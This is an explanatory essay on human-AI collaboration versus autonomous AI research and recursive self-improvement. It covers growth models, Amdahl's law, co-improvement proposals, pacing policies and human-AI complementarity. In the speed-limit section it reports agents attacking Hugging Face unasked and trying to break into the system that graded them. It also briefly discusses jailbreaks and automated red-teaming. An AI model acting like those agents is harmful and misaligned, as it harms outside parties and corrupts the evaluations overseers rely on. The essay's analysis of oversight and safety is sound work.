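# Human-agent collaboration in scientific research compared with autonomous AI research

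## What collaboration, autonomous research and self-improvement mean

Human-agent collaboration in research is scientific work that people and AI agents share. An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as code, search and laboratory software. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent can go through fifty papers, write a program, run it, find the error and try again. Since agents can now carry out much of a research project, a laboratory can pair them with its scientists or hand them a question and wait for the result. When the question is how to build better AI, handing over the work leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improved system carries out the next round.

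Research can get faster without getting better or safer, although people who compare these ways of working often treat the three as one question. Suppose an agent finishes a three-week study in two days. If it trained a model on the same questions it later used to test the model, the study is worse than the slow one would have been. If nobody followed what the agent did on the laboratory's computers, the work may also have been less safe.

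### Two ideas from the 1960s

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence was a 1957 log of his own working hours, which he acknowledged was a sample of one. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time had gone into preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then needed only seconds to see what he wanted to know. He also noticed that his choice of what to attempt had depended more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on his intellectual ability. If the same is true of other scientists, a machine that takes over the clerical work changes which questions they ask as well as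 how fast they answer them.

Licklider contrasted this partnership with "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, leaving people to do whatever could not feasibly be automated. He did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that thinking would belong to machines alone in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years." Using an Air Force study group's forecast, he estimated that the partnership might be useful for about 15 years, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500."

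In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) considered what might come after that interim. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good raised the safety problem in the same paper, writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

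Good saw no conflict between the ultraintelligent machine and Licklider's partnership. Until such a machine existed, he thought, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the human supplying imagination. He was not sure that this division would hold, since much of what passes for imagination in chess can be reduced to routine. Both men expected the partnership to come before machines became independent. Some current proposals treat partnership and independence as alternatives. One is Weston and Foerster's co-improvement, in which AI does AI research with people so that both become more able.

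### One project under four arrangements

In a hypothetical project, a laboratory trains small language models to answer chemistry questions, and its training texts contain many near-copies of the same passages. The research question is whether the models would do better without the copies.

Someone first has to choose this question over others. The next step is to read what other researchers have found about repeated text. The hypothesis is that copies waste training on passages the model has already learned. The design is to train one version of the model on the full collection and another on the cleaned collection, with five training runs each and a set of test questions that appear in neither. Execution means filtering the texts and running the training. In the analysis, someone compares the difference in scores between the two versions with the spread between runs. Checking means looking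 for other explanations, such as test questions that slipped into one of the two collections. Writing means presenting the result so that outsiders can judge it.

| Stage | AI as a tool | AI as a collaborator | Delegated project | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People, from options they discuss with the agent | People | Agent |
| Reading | People, with summaries from a model | Agent, with additions and corrections from people | Agent | Agent |
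| Hypothesis | People | Both, over several rounds | Agent | Agent |
| Design | People | Agent drafts, people revise | Agent | Agent |
| Execution | People, with some code from a model | Agent; people can stop or redirect a run | Agent | Agent |
| Analysis | People, with plots from a model | Both | Agent | Agent |
| Checking | People | People, with automatic tests | Agent, with automatic tests; people read the final report | Automatic tests or other agents |
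| Writing | People, with a model as editor | Both | Agent | Agent; the result goes into the next model |

The columns differ most in where a person can still change the course of the work. With AI as a tool, a person decides every step. With AI as a collaborator, the agent works through long stretches, and people intervene when something looks wrong. For example, a chemist might notice in the interim scores that the whole gain comes from questions about solvents, and have the agent rewrite the test. Autonomous AI research means delegating the project. People set the question and the budget at the start, agents take every step after that, and people see the work again only when it is finished.

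In a closed loop, people no longer make those opening decisions either. The cleaned texts are used to train a better model, which then runs the agent, and the agent picks what to study next. An agent can work alone on a battery or a protein without such a loop, because a better battery does not make the agent better at research.

These arrangements are points on a scale. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) borrows one from an essay by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The scale starts before 2023, when people wrote all the code, then moves to coding with a chatbot's help, to coding agents that work alone, and to the present, when agents delegate work to other agents. At the far end, agents design and train their own successors. A laboratory can work at different points on the scale within one project, for example by delegating all of the execution but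 choosing the question itself.

The border between tool and collaborator is the hardest to draw, and the research on "human-AI teams" does not settle it. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers into five kinds of team, using categories from the psychology of human teams. One category is interdependence: members may each add a piece without interacting, work in sequence, go back and forth in pairs, or all work jointly as a unit. Another is whether members could do one another's jobs. The review excluded 111 of 252 papers because they used the phrase only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, and did not describe the set-up further.

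Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they read 86 papers in full for *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*. Only 20 of the papers specified who could see the AI's output. The "team" label covered both an endoscopist reviewing videos with AI advice and a simulated intensive-care team coordinating with an agent. The endoscopist's results are evidence about advice to one person, and we can learn little from them about how several clinicians work together. In science, a mathematician alone with a chatbot and a ten-person laboratory that shares an agent are both "teams," but a result from one may not apply to the other.

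### Scaffolds, verifiers and research judgment

An agent's performance depends on both its language model and its scaffold, the code that manages the model's search, memory, tools and checks. Some sources call the scaffold a harness. Two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they use different scaffolds, so a test of an agent always measures the model and scaffold together.

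A verifier is a procedure that checks a result without human judgment, such as a proof checker in mathematics or a score on held-out test questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats the reliability of such signals as decisive for every form of self-improvement. In the invented project, the verifier is the chemistry score. It can establish that the model with the cleaned texts got more answers right, but not that the question was worth three weeks, that a two-point gain over five runs is too weak to publish, or that the laboratory should have dropped the idea after the first run. Those decisions take research judgment, which researchers often call research taste. It is the ability to choose questions, see when evidence is too weak and abandon a failing approach. People can withdraw from a project with less loss when a verifier measures almost all of its worth than when the project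 depends on judgment.

### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose that independent graders mark the finished chemistry study out of 100 points:

- scientist alone: 60
- agent alone: 75
- scientist with agent: 70

The team beats the scientist by 10 points, so it shows human augmentation, which means that the human-AI team does better than the human alone. But it scores 5 points less than the agent, so it does not show human-AI synergy, which means that the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. A team score of 80 would have shown both. The two definitions come from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They insist on synergy because, if the combination is no better than its stronger member, one might as well use that member alone.

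A finding of synergy can also go out of date. A team that scores 70 has synergy while the best agent alone scores 65. If a new agent scores 75 alone, the team no longer has synergy, even though its own score hasn't changed.

Most experiments cannot detect synergy because they never test the AI by itself. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI and found augmentation but no synergy on average. Only 171 of those effects, about 9 percent, came with an AI-alone comparison. The rest cannot show a laboratory whether a team would outperform an agent working alone.

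Vaccaro and colleagues express each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. If the graders' marks in the example have a standard deviation of 20 points, the scientist's 10-point gain is a g of about 0.5. The measure makes very different experiments comparable, but a shorter completion time counts as better performance, so a positive g may mean better work or only quicker work.

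### Three claims about AI that improves AI

People often switch between claims of very different strength when they argue about recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses AI-assisted AI research, feedback loops and recursive self-improvement under separate headings, a distinction worth keeping.

The weakest claim is that AI assists AI research. A model that writes the text filter in the chemistry project has assisted AI research, but we can't infer anything about the next project from this.

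A stronger claim is that better AI gives better assistance. This would be true if the model trained on the cleaned texts wrote a better filter than its predecessor had. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, describe how AI speeds up research, and how the progress lets developers run faster, more capable and more numerous AI systems, which may speed up research again. They expect full automation to have the largest effect, but they think it plausible that a partial loop already exists, in which AI creates or selects training data for the next generation of models. People can take part at every stage of such a loop.

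The strongest claim, that the process sustains itself without people, combines two ideas. One is full automation. The other is what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. This definition allows constant inputs, so a laboratory that keeps the same hundred researchers for ten years could meet it. Replacing all hundred with agents would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, although the paper notes that some writers have treated full automation as enough.

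Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how fast research productivity grows compared with the difficulty of finding further improvements. Suppose the first improvement takes 100 days and every improvement makes research 10 percent more productive. If each improvement is 5 percent harder to find than the last, it takes 1.05/1.10 of the previous time, so the second takes about 95 days, the third 91 and the eleventh 63. If each is 15 percent harder, the second takes about 105 days and the eleventh 156. Progress speeds up only in the first case, even if agents do all the work in both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where an improvement in AI research ability adds enough future productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty, rather than at any particular level of intelligence.

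Good left this condition out and argued that reaching a certain level of intelligence would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Whether the condition holds today is unknown. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, current evaluations measure parts of the loop but do not yet show how much a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later AI development.

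Self-improvement is recursive when each version of a system is better at optimizing the versions after it. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on applying such loops to safety, takes this definition from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes recursive systems from those that modify themselves and those that improve within a fixed algorithm. AIDE², an AI research agent, has a loop with this structure, in which each accepted rewrite of the agent becomes the agent that the next round edits. *ReSI* also separates bounded loops, which a fixed outside evaluator judges, from open-ended ones, which can also change the criteria for improvement. Even with nobody present, a bounded loop can still depend on a human decision if people chose the test, while an open-ended loop can revise that decision.

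### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments are the best way to measure augmentation, and also synergy if they include an AI-alone condition. They are less suited to measuring how scientists' skills change over the years. Reports of joint discoveries in biology and mathematics can show that a team of people and agents reached a result, but they usually have no comparison group, so they cannot show that neither side would have reached it alone. Researchers also seldom write up failed partnerships. In mathematics, a proof checker can determine whether the result is correct, but not who contributed what.

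Usage records track which parts of the work people delegate and which they keep, across large numbers of real projects, but they don't measure how well the delegated work is done. Tests of agents working alone provide a comparison that most team experiments lack. In a shadow evaluation, for example, an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. Studies of oversight measure whether people notice when an agent's work is wrong or has drifted from its task, which is more directly relevant to safety than any score for quality or speed. Researchers can use economic and mathematical models to work out what conditions a self-improvement loop would need to sustain itself, but they need measurements from other sources to tell whether those conditions hold.

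## Arguments for autonomous self-improvement and for co-improvement

The case for taking people out of AI research is mainly about speed. Agents work around the clock, a laboratory can run as many copies as its computers allow, and every improvement they find may make the next agents better at finding more. Supporters of co-improvement reply that people and agents working together would make faster and safer progress than agents alone. Economists have expressed the argument for autonomy in equations, so readers can check which numbers it depends on. The argument for co-improvement has no such model, but a simple formula from computing shows roughly what its supporters would have to prove.

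### A model of software that improves itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, starts from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the AI version, A stands for the level of the software. If A doubles, a laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the computing. S stands for research effort, and the rate of progress is

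dA/dt = A^(1−b) × S^m

The exponent m measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of improvement if m = 1, but would make it only 1.4 times as fast if m = 0.5, for instance because researchers repeat one another's experiments or wait for one another's results. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of S^m / A^b, so a team of constant size makes smaller percentage gains as the software gets better. If b is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain has halved by the time the software is four times as good. Earlier economic research found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress took an ever larger research effort.

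Now suppose agents supply the effort. If better software lets a laboratory run proportionally more agents on the same computers, S grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(m−b). Growth then accelerates when m is larger than b and slows down when m is smaller, which makes the threshold from the previous section exact.

If m = 0.6, b = 0.4, and the first doubling of A takes a year, each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and A would become infinite in less than eight years. Infinitely good software is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call such growth hyperbolic and note that frictions in finite systems typically slow it into an S-shaped curve long before that point. It is unknown at what point those frictions would set in for AI research.

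*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that research can also accelerate in calendar time because more contributors work in parallel and share their findings. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, most of them agents.

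A workforce a hundred times larger would make research ten times faster if m is 0.5, but only 2.5 times faster if m is 0.2. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 report on this limit by Phil Trammell of the research institute Epoch AI, titled "Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity."

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

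Measuring m and b separately is hard, but their ratio can be estimated from past growth. When A grows at a steady rate, growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty, so m/b equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of S. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that both have roughly tripled every year. The computing needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by about two thirds a year, while the laboratories' staff and chips have each roughly tripled annually. The ratio is therefore about 1, which is on the border if effort grows in step with A.

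The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The paper lists figures for software progress from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold a year, when researchers count every stage of development. With these figures, the same division gives ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1.

Research effort also doesn't have to grow in step with A, because agents can do only part of the research. The economists therefore split this link in two: better software produces more capable models, and more capable models add research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. In past data, doubling training compute added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling A does the same. With m/b at 1, the loop sustains itself if every extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores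 one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

The economists roughly estimate the real gain at 9 percent per point. Anthropic's models rose by 16 points between February 2025, when estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero, and the release of Opus 4.8. In a survey this year, the company's engineers estimated a fourfold gain from AI, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. On these numbers, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would have to be. The paper says the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain per point may be even lower.

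I would not put much weight on the distance between 9 and 15.

If software improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and a 9 percent gain would be enough. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. However, research effort has recently grown much faster than the assumed tripling, which would raise the threshold unless software progress has kept pace. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what advanced AI systems can do, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration."

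Even a loop that passes the threshold may stall. Suppose two procedures each use half of the computing in a training run, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce its computing to nothing, the run still needs half as much computing as before, and progress stops until someone improves the other procedure. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers they name think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements.

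Computing power may be the tighter limit. Agents that produce ten times as many ideas need chips to test them, and Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some algorithmic improvements also help mainly in larger models, so if computing power for training stopped growing, a laboratory could have better algorithms and be unable to benefit from them.

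### How much people slow a project down

The limit that matters most in the dispute over co-improvement is human time. Let s be the share of a project's original duration that stays human, and let agents do the rest k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1−s)/k)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and 20 of those days still require human work. Agents that work 20 times faster cut the other 80 days to 4. The project now takes 24 days, which is about 4.2 times faster. With infinitely fast agents it would still take 20 days, so it can never be more than 5 times faster. A researcher who starts a second project while agents work on the first can get closer to that limit but cannot pass it, because every project still takes 20 of her days.

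Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* applies it to the company's own work, where agents now write code faster than people can review it.

A laboratory trying to speed up its research soon gains more from reducing human time than from using faster agents. If agents take over 10 of the 20 days of human work in a project, the project takes 14.5 days. If agents do everything, it takes 5 days.

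The formula doesn't account for the quality of the work. Suppose that every project with people in it yields something useful, while agents alone often waste their 5 days. The agents would still produce useful results faster than the 24-day team if more than about one project in five succeeded. This assumes that sorting good projects from bad takes no time, which is nearly true when a verifier can do it. If a person needs 3 days to check each finished project, more than one in three must succeed for agents alone to be faster. The case for keeping people in the work is therefore strongest where agents fail often and failure takes a long time to detect. AIDE², the agent that rewrites itself, can judge its rewrites by a score, so it works under the conditions that favor autonomy.

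### Weston and Foerster's case for co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, propose that developers train AI to do AI research with people instead of trying to remove people from it. Foerster had co-written *The AI Scientist* (2024), an attempt to automate research from end to end. Weston and Foerster distinguish their approach from such systems by its goal, which is better research rather than more papers through full automation.

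The two want people and AI to share every major research activity. Together they would identify problems, build benchmarks, devise methods, design and run experiments, and work out why a method failed. They would also develop safety methods and the values a model should follow, design the computing systems, put results into practice and write them up. For larger groups, AI would help bring together many people's views and structure their debates. In the chemistry project from the previous section, the agent would help choose the question, and the chemist would still help run the experiment.

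Weston and Foerster think that developers can train this kind of collaboration as they have trained coding. Models became good at programming after laboratories built tests and training data for it, whereas skill at working with researchers has so far been a by-product of general progress. They therefore call for benchmarks of research collaboration and training to improve scores on them. The analogy is plausible, but developers would probably get far less training data for the same money, because a test of collaboration needs a researcher or a convincing substitute, while a coding test can run in seconds with no one present.

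They argue that co-improvement would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things and AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. They point to past changes of direction in AI, such as the combination of the ImageNet picture collection with the AlexNet network. Researchers found each of these only after much effort and many dead ends, and a good collaborator should shorten the search. But they don't estimate how much time people would save by avoiding dead ends or how much they would add by being slow, and the paper contains no experiment or growth model. Because the argument rests on what AI can't yet do, it gets weaker as AI improves.

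Anthropic's essay describes AI progress differently. In its account, ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. If this is right, agents can take over most of the work without being able to come up with an idea like the transformer. But if further progress depends on another such idea, those agents will spend their time refining an approach that has reached its limit, and researchers who work with AI, as Weston and Foerster propose, would have the advantage.

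Co-improvement should also be easier to steer, because people who take part at every step can change direction before the work is finished. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" in a way that ignores what people need, and people who see only the final result can't correct it partway through. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on researchers noticing when an agent goes wrong. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the evidence on oversight is more relevant to it than anything in the paper.

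Weston and Foerster hope that AI with superhuman skill in machine learning theory could help develop provably safe systems. They also argue that some current harms come from too little capability. For example, they say a model falls for a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards, because it does not understand what is happening. That may be true of jailbreaks, but a more capable model is also more useful to someone who intends harm, and they acknowledge that the potential for harm grows with capability. Automated research could pursue the same safety methods, but collaboration gives people a chance to decide what counts as safe and to stop when the methods do not work.

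### Whether co-improvement is an alternative or a stage

Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, as in the approach they oppose. They also envision a world in which people are "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of decisions. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a system that can improve itself no longer needs people for the technical work. People remain necessary only if someone has decided that they must approve what the system does.

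As a way of building technology, co-improvement is a temporary stage, much like Licklider's partnership. It could become a lasting alternative if laboratories or governments reserved certain decisions for people even when agents could make them faster. The paper doesn't propose such a rule or say who would enforce it.

Even if co-improvement is only a temporary stage, it can affect what comes after it. Ten years of joint research might produce scientists who understand how the systems work, agents that explain their choices in terms people can follow, and safety methods tested on several generations of models. A laboratory that had spent those years trying to automate the whole research process might have none of these. This seems a better argument for co-improvement than the one about speed, because it holds even if people eventually stop being useful to the research, provided the stage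 lasts long enough to produce these benefits.

### Why some developers pursue self-improvement

Jeff Clune, another co-author of *The AI Scientist*, has drawn a different conclusion and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. He writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the dangers. He believes superintelligence could cure diseases, create abundance and relieve pressure on the environment, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He also considers self-improving AI inevitable, so he wants people who care about safety to build it.

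The benefits Clune lists are reasons to want very capable AI. They favor autonomous self-improvement only if it would produce such AI sooner than co-improvement, or if co-improvement never would, and he does not compare the two. Inevitability is a weaker reason than it looks, because an inevitable development can still arrive earlier or later. Another company in the field may bring the date forward, even if its founders are more careful than their competitors. Clune does not weigh that risk against the good that careful builders can do.

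His other argument is that automated methods can search for surprising abilities and failures in advanced models so that developers can fix them. He and his colleagues have developed such methods, including Rainbow Teaming and Automated Capability Discovery. These searches can cover far more cases than people could try by hand. This is a good reason to automate safety testing, but a laboratory can do that without letting the tested model build its successor. The search also needs a standard for what counts as a failure, and that standard may change in an open-ended loop.

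Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement as a possibility to prepare for. Its essay considers three futures: progress stalls, agents do most of the work while people set directions and judge results, or AI systems build their own successors. The company thinks it is probably heading into the second, which divides labor much as co-improvement does. It also argues that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

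The essay argues that progress would compound even without such taste, because people who keep only a single-digit percentage of the work can each direct far more of it. By Amdahl's law, reducing the human share from 20 percent to 5 percent raises the maximum speed-up from 5-fold to 20-fold. But the growth model shows how a large one-time gain could occur without a self-sustaining loop.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI named March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Spending at the company suggests that agents are quickly becoming part of its research. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from an OpenAI report reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an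 AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 were more doubtful about speed. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines hardware with better software, would triple its pace by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave 8 percent. These forecasts are compatible with OpenAI's target, because an automated researcher could arrive by March 2028 without tripling the pace of growth.

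### The pressure to remove slow steps

Competition makes it harder to keep people involved in research. If two laboratories have agents that are 20 times faster than people, the one that keeps 20 percent of the work for humans speeds up by a factor of 4.2, while a rival that keeps only 5 percent speeds up by a factor of 10. The slower laboratory falls behind unless its people prevent enough mistakes to make up the difference. Genewein and colleagues expect the same pressure across the economy, because tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, which gives employers more reason to automate them.

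The claim that joint research is faster matters more to the case for co-improvement than Weston and Foerster acknowledge. If it is true, competing laboratories will adopt joint research out of self-interest, without enforcement. If joint research is safer but not faster, a laboratory that adopts it will be at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, and keeping people involved would take an agreement or a law.

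Anthropic would welcome more time, but it similarly fears that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. A pause by one laboratory would mostly change who is in front. A joint pause would require developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. That is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever kept going in secret could take the lead. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

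### Calls for a speed limit

Three months later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought that recursive self-improvement should proceed "very carefully, if at all." His claim of faster progress is compatible with the economists' estimate that the loop does not yet sustain itself, since AI can greatly speed up research while laboratories keep adding chips and staff.

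Amodei's other concern was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to break into the system that graded them. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that the international talks could include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. However, according to The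 Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed restrictions on advanced chips.

Slowing AI development helps only if people use the extra time to make it safer. Amodei thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behavior that safety researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, but this does not prove danger, because existing safeguards may have some margin. By the same reasoning, slower progress narrows the gap only if control improves faster than capability.

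In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. As a first voluntary step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could lengthen over time.

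The rule delays the step that makes self-improvement recursive, giving staff two weeks to examine a new model before it helps build the next one. Research with the previous model can continue, so each wait sets the company back by less than 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and critical levels of capability. Six waits add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the shortest delay that Amodei had hoped for in September.

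## When a human-AI team outperforms both of its members

Weston and Foerster argue for joint research on the grounds that people and AI are good at different things. That makes it possible for a team to outperform both of its members, but the team also has to work out whose answer to use when the two disagree. How hard this is depends on how good each member is and how often they make the same mistakes.

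### A team that answers 100 questions

Suppose a scientist and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The scientist is right on 70, the AI is right on 80, and both are right on 60. So only the scientist is right on 10 questions, only the AI is right on 20, and both are wrong on the remaining 10. When they agree, the team keeps their answer, which is right 60 times and wrong 10 times. They disagree on the other 30 questions, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them is always right. If the team settles a fraction p of these disagreements correctly, it scores

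60 + 30p

A team that settles its disagreements by tossing a coin scores 75, which is better than the scientist but worse than the AI. To beat the AI, the team has to settle more than two thirds of them correctly (p > 2/3). Always siding with the AI would settle exactly two thirds correctly, so the team needs some way of telling when the AI is wrong. It can score at most 90, because neither member knows the answer to the last 10 questions.

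Now suppose the AI improves to 95 while the scientist stays at 70, and both are right on 68. They disagree on 29 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of these. The team scores 68 + 29p, where p is the share of disagreements it resolves correctly, so it beats the AI only if p exceeds 27/29, or about 93 percent. It can score at most 97. Even if the scientist insists on the two answers that only she gets right, she can wrongly overrule the AI only once if the team is to stay ahead. With the weaker AI, she could have insisted on the 10 answers that only she got right and wrongly overruled it nine times, and the team would still have come out ahead.

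Augmentation is much easier. With the better AI, even the coin-tossing team scores 82.5, far above the scientist's 70. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people advised by a more accurate AI can improve just by always following its advice.

### Why shared mistakes matter

The two scores alone do not determine how much a team can gain. With the scientist at 70 and the AI at 80, the number of questions that both get right can be anything from 50 to 70:

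| Both right | Only the scientist right | Only the AI right | Disagreements to settle correctly | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | more than 60% | 100 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 | more than 67% | 90 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | synergy impossible | 80 |

If the scientist is right only where the AI is also right, she adds no correct answers. If they are never wrong on the same question, the team could in principle answer every question correctly. Independent errors would give an overlap of 56. A larger overlap means the errors are positively correlated, and a smaller one means they are negatively correlated, so each member tends to be right where the other is wrong.

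Negative correlation is especially useful to people who don't know how far to trust the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that it lets a decision maker choose strategies guaranteed to improve the expected result, even when she is unsure how good the AI's information is compared with her own.

In practice, people and AI share some mistakes, but fewer than two people or two AIs do. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 1,200 photographs, at four levels of distortion, into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. The judgments of a person and a network correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*,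 found a similar pattern in current language models, with an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, but 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

Steyvers and colleagues also worked out how much a second opinion is worth. In their model, each member's evidence has a strength d, which measures how far the correct label stands out from the noise. If two members have strengths d₁ and d₂ and a correlation of ρ, the strength of their combined evidence is

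√[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

For two equally good members, this simplifies to d√[2/(1 + ρ)]. Two networks with a correlation of 0.7 together provide evidence about 8 percent stronger than either provides alone, while a person and a network with a correlation of 0.4 gain about 20 percent.

The advantage of mixing people and machines soon disappears when the members are unequal. Steyvers and colleagues counted a mixed pair as a success only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This test is harder than synergy, because a team has to beat two AIs instead of one, but it is realistic for a laboratory, which can always use a second model instead of a person. With correlations of 0.4 and 0.7, the formula requires the weaker member's evidence to be almost four fifths as strong as the stronger member's. If the errors of people and networks were entirely uncorrelated, about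 two fifths would be enough. In their data, as in the model, mixed pairs won only when the difference in accuracy fell within a narrow range.

According to the formula, combined evidence is never weaker than the stronger member's evidence alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes that people who use AI advice perfectly cannot do worse for having it. They gain less from the advice if they are experts or if the AI's information overlaps with what they already know. So if a team does worse than its better member, it is using the two opinions badly.

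### How teams settle disagreements

One way to settle a disagreement between a person and an AI is to compare their confidence. In the photograph experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used a formula to combine the answers of one person and one network. For the most distorted pictures, the combined answer was right 64 percent of the time when the formula used only the two members' answers, and 75 percent when it also used their confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse.

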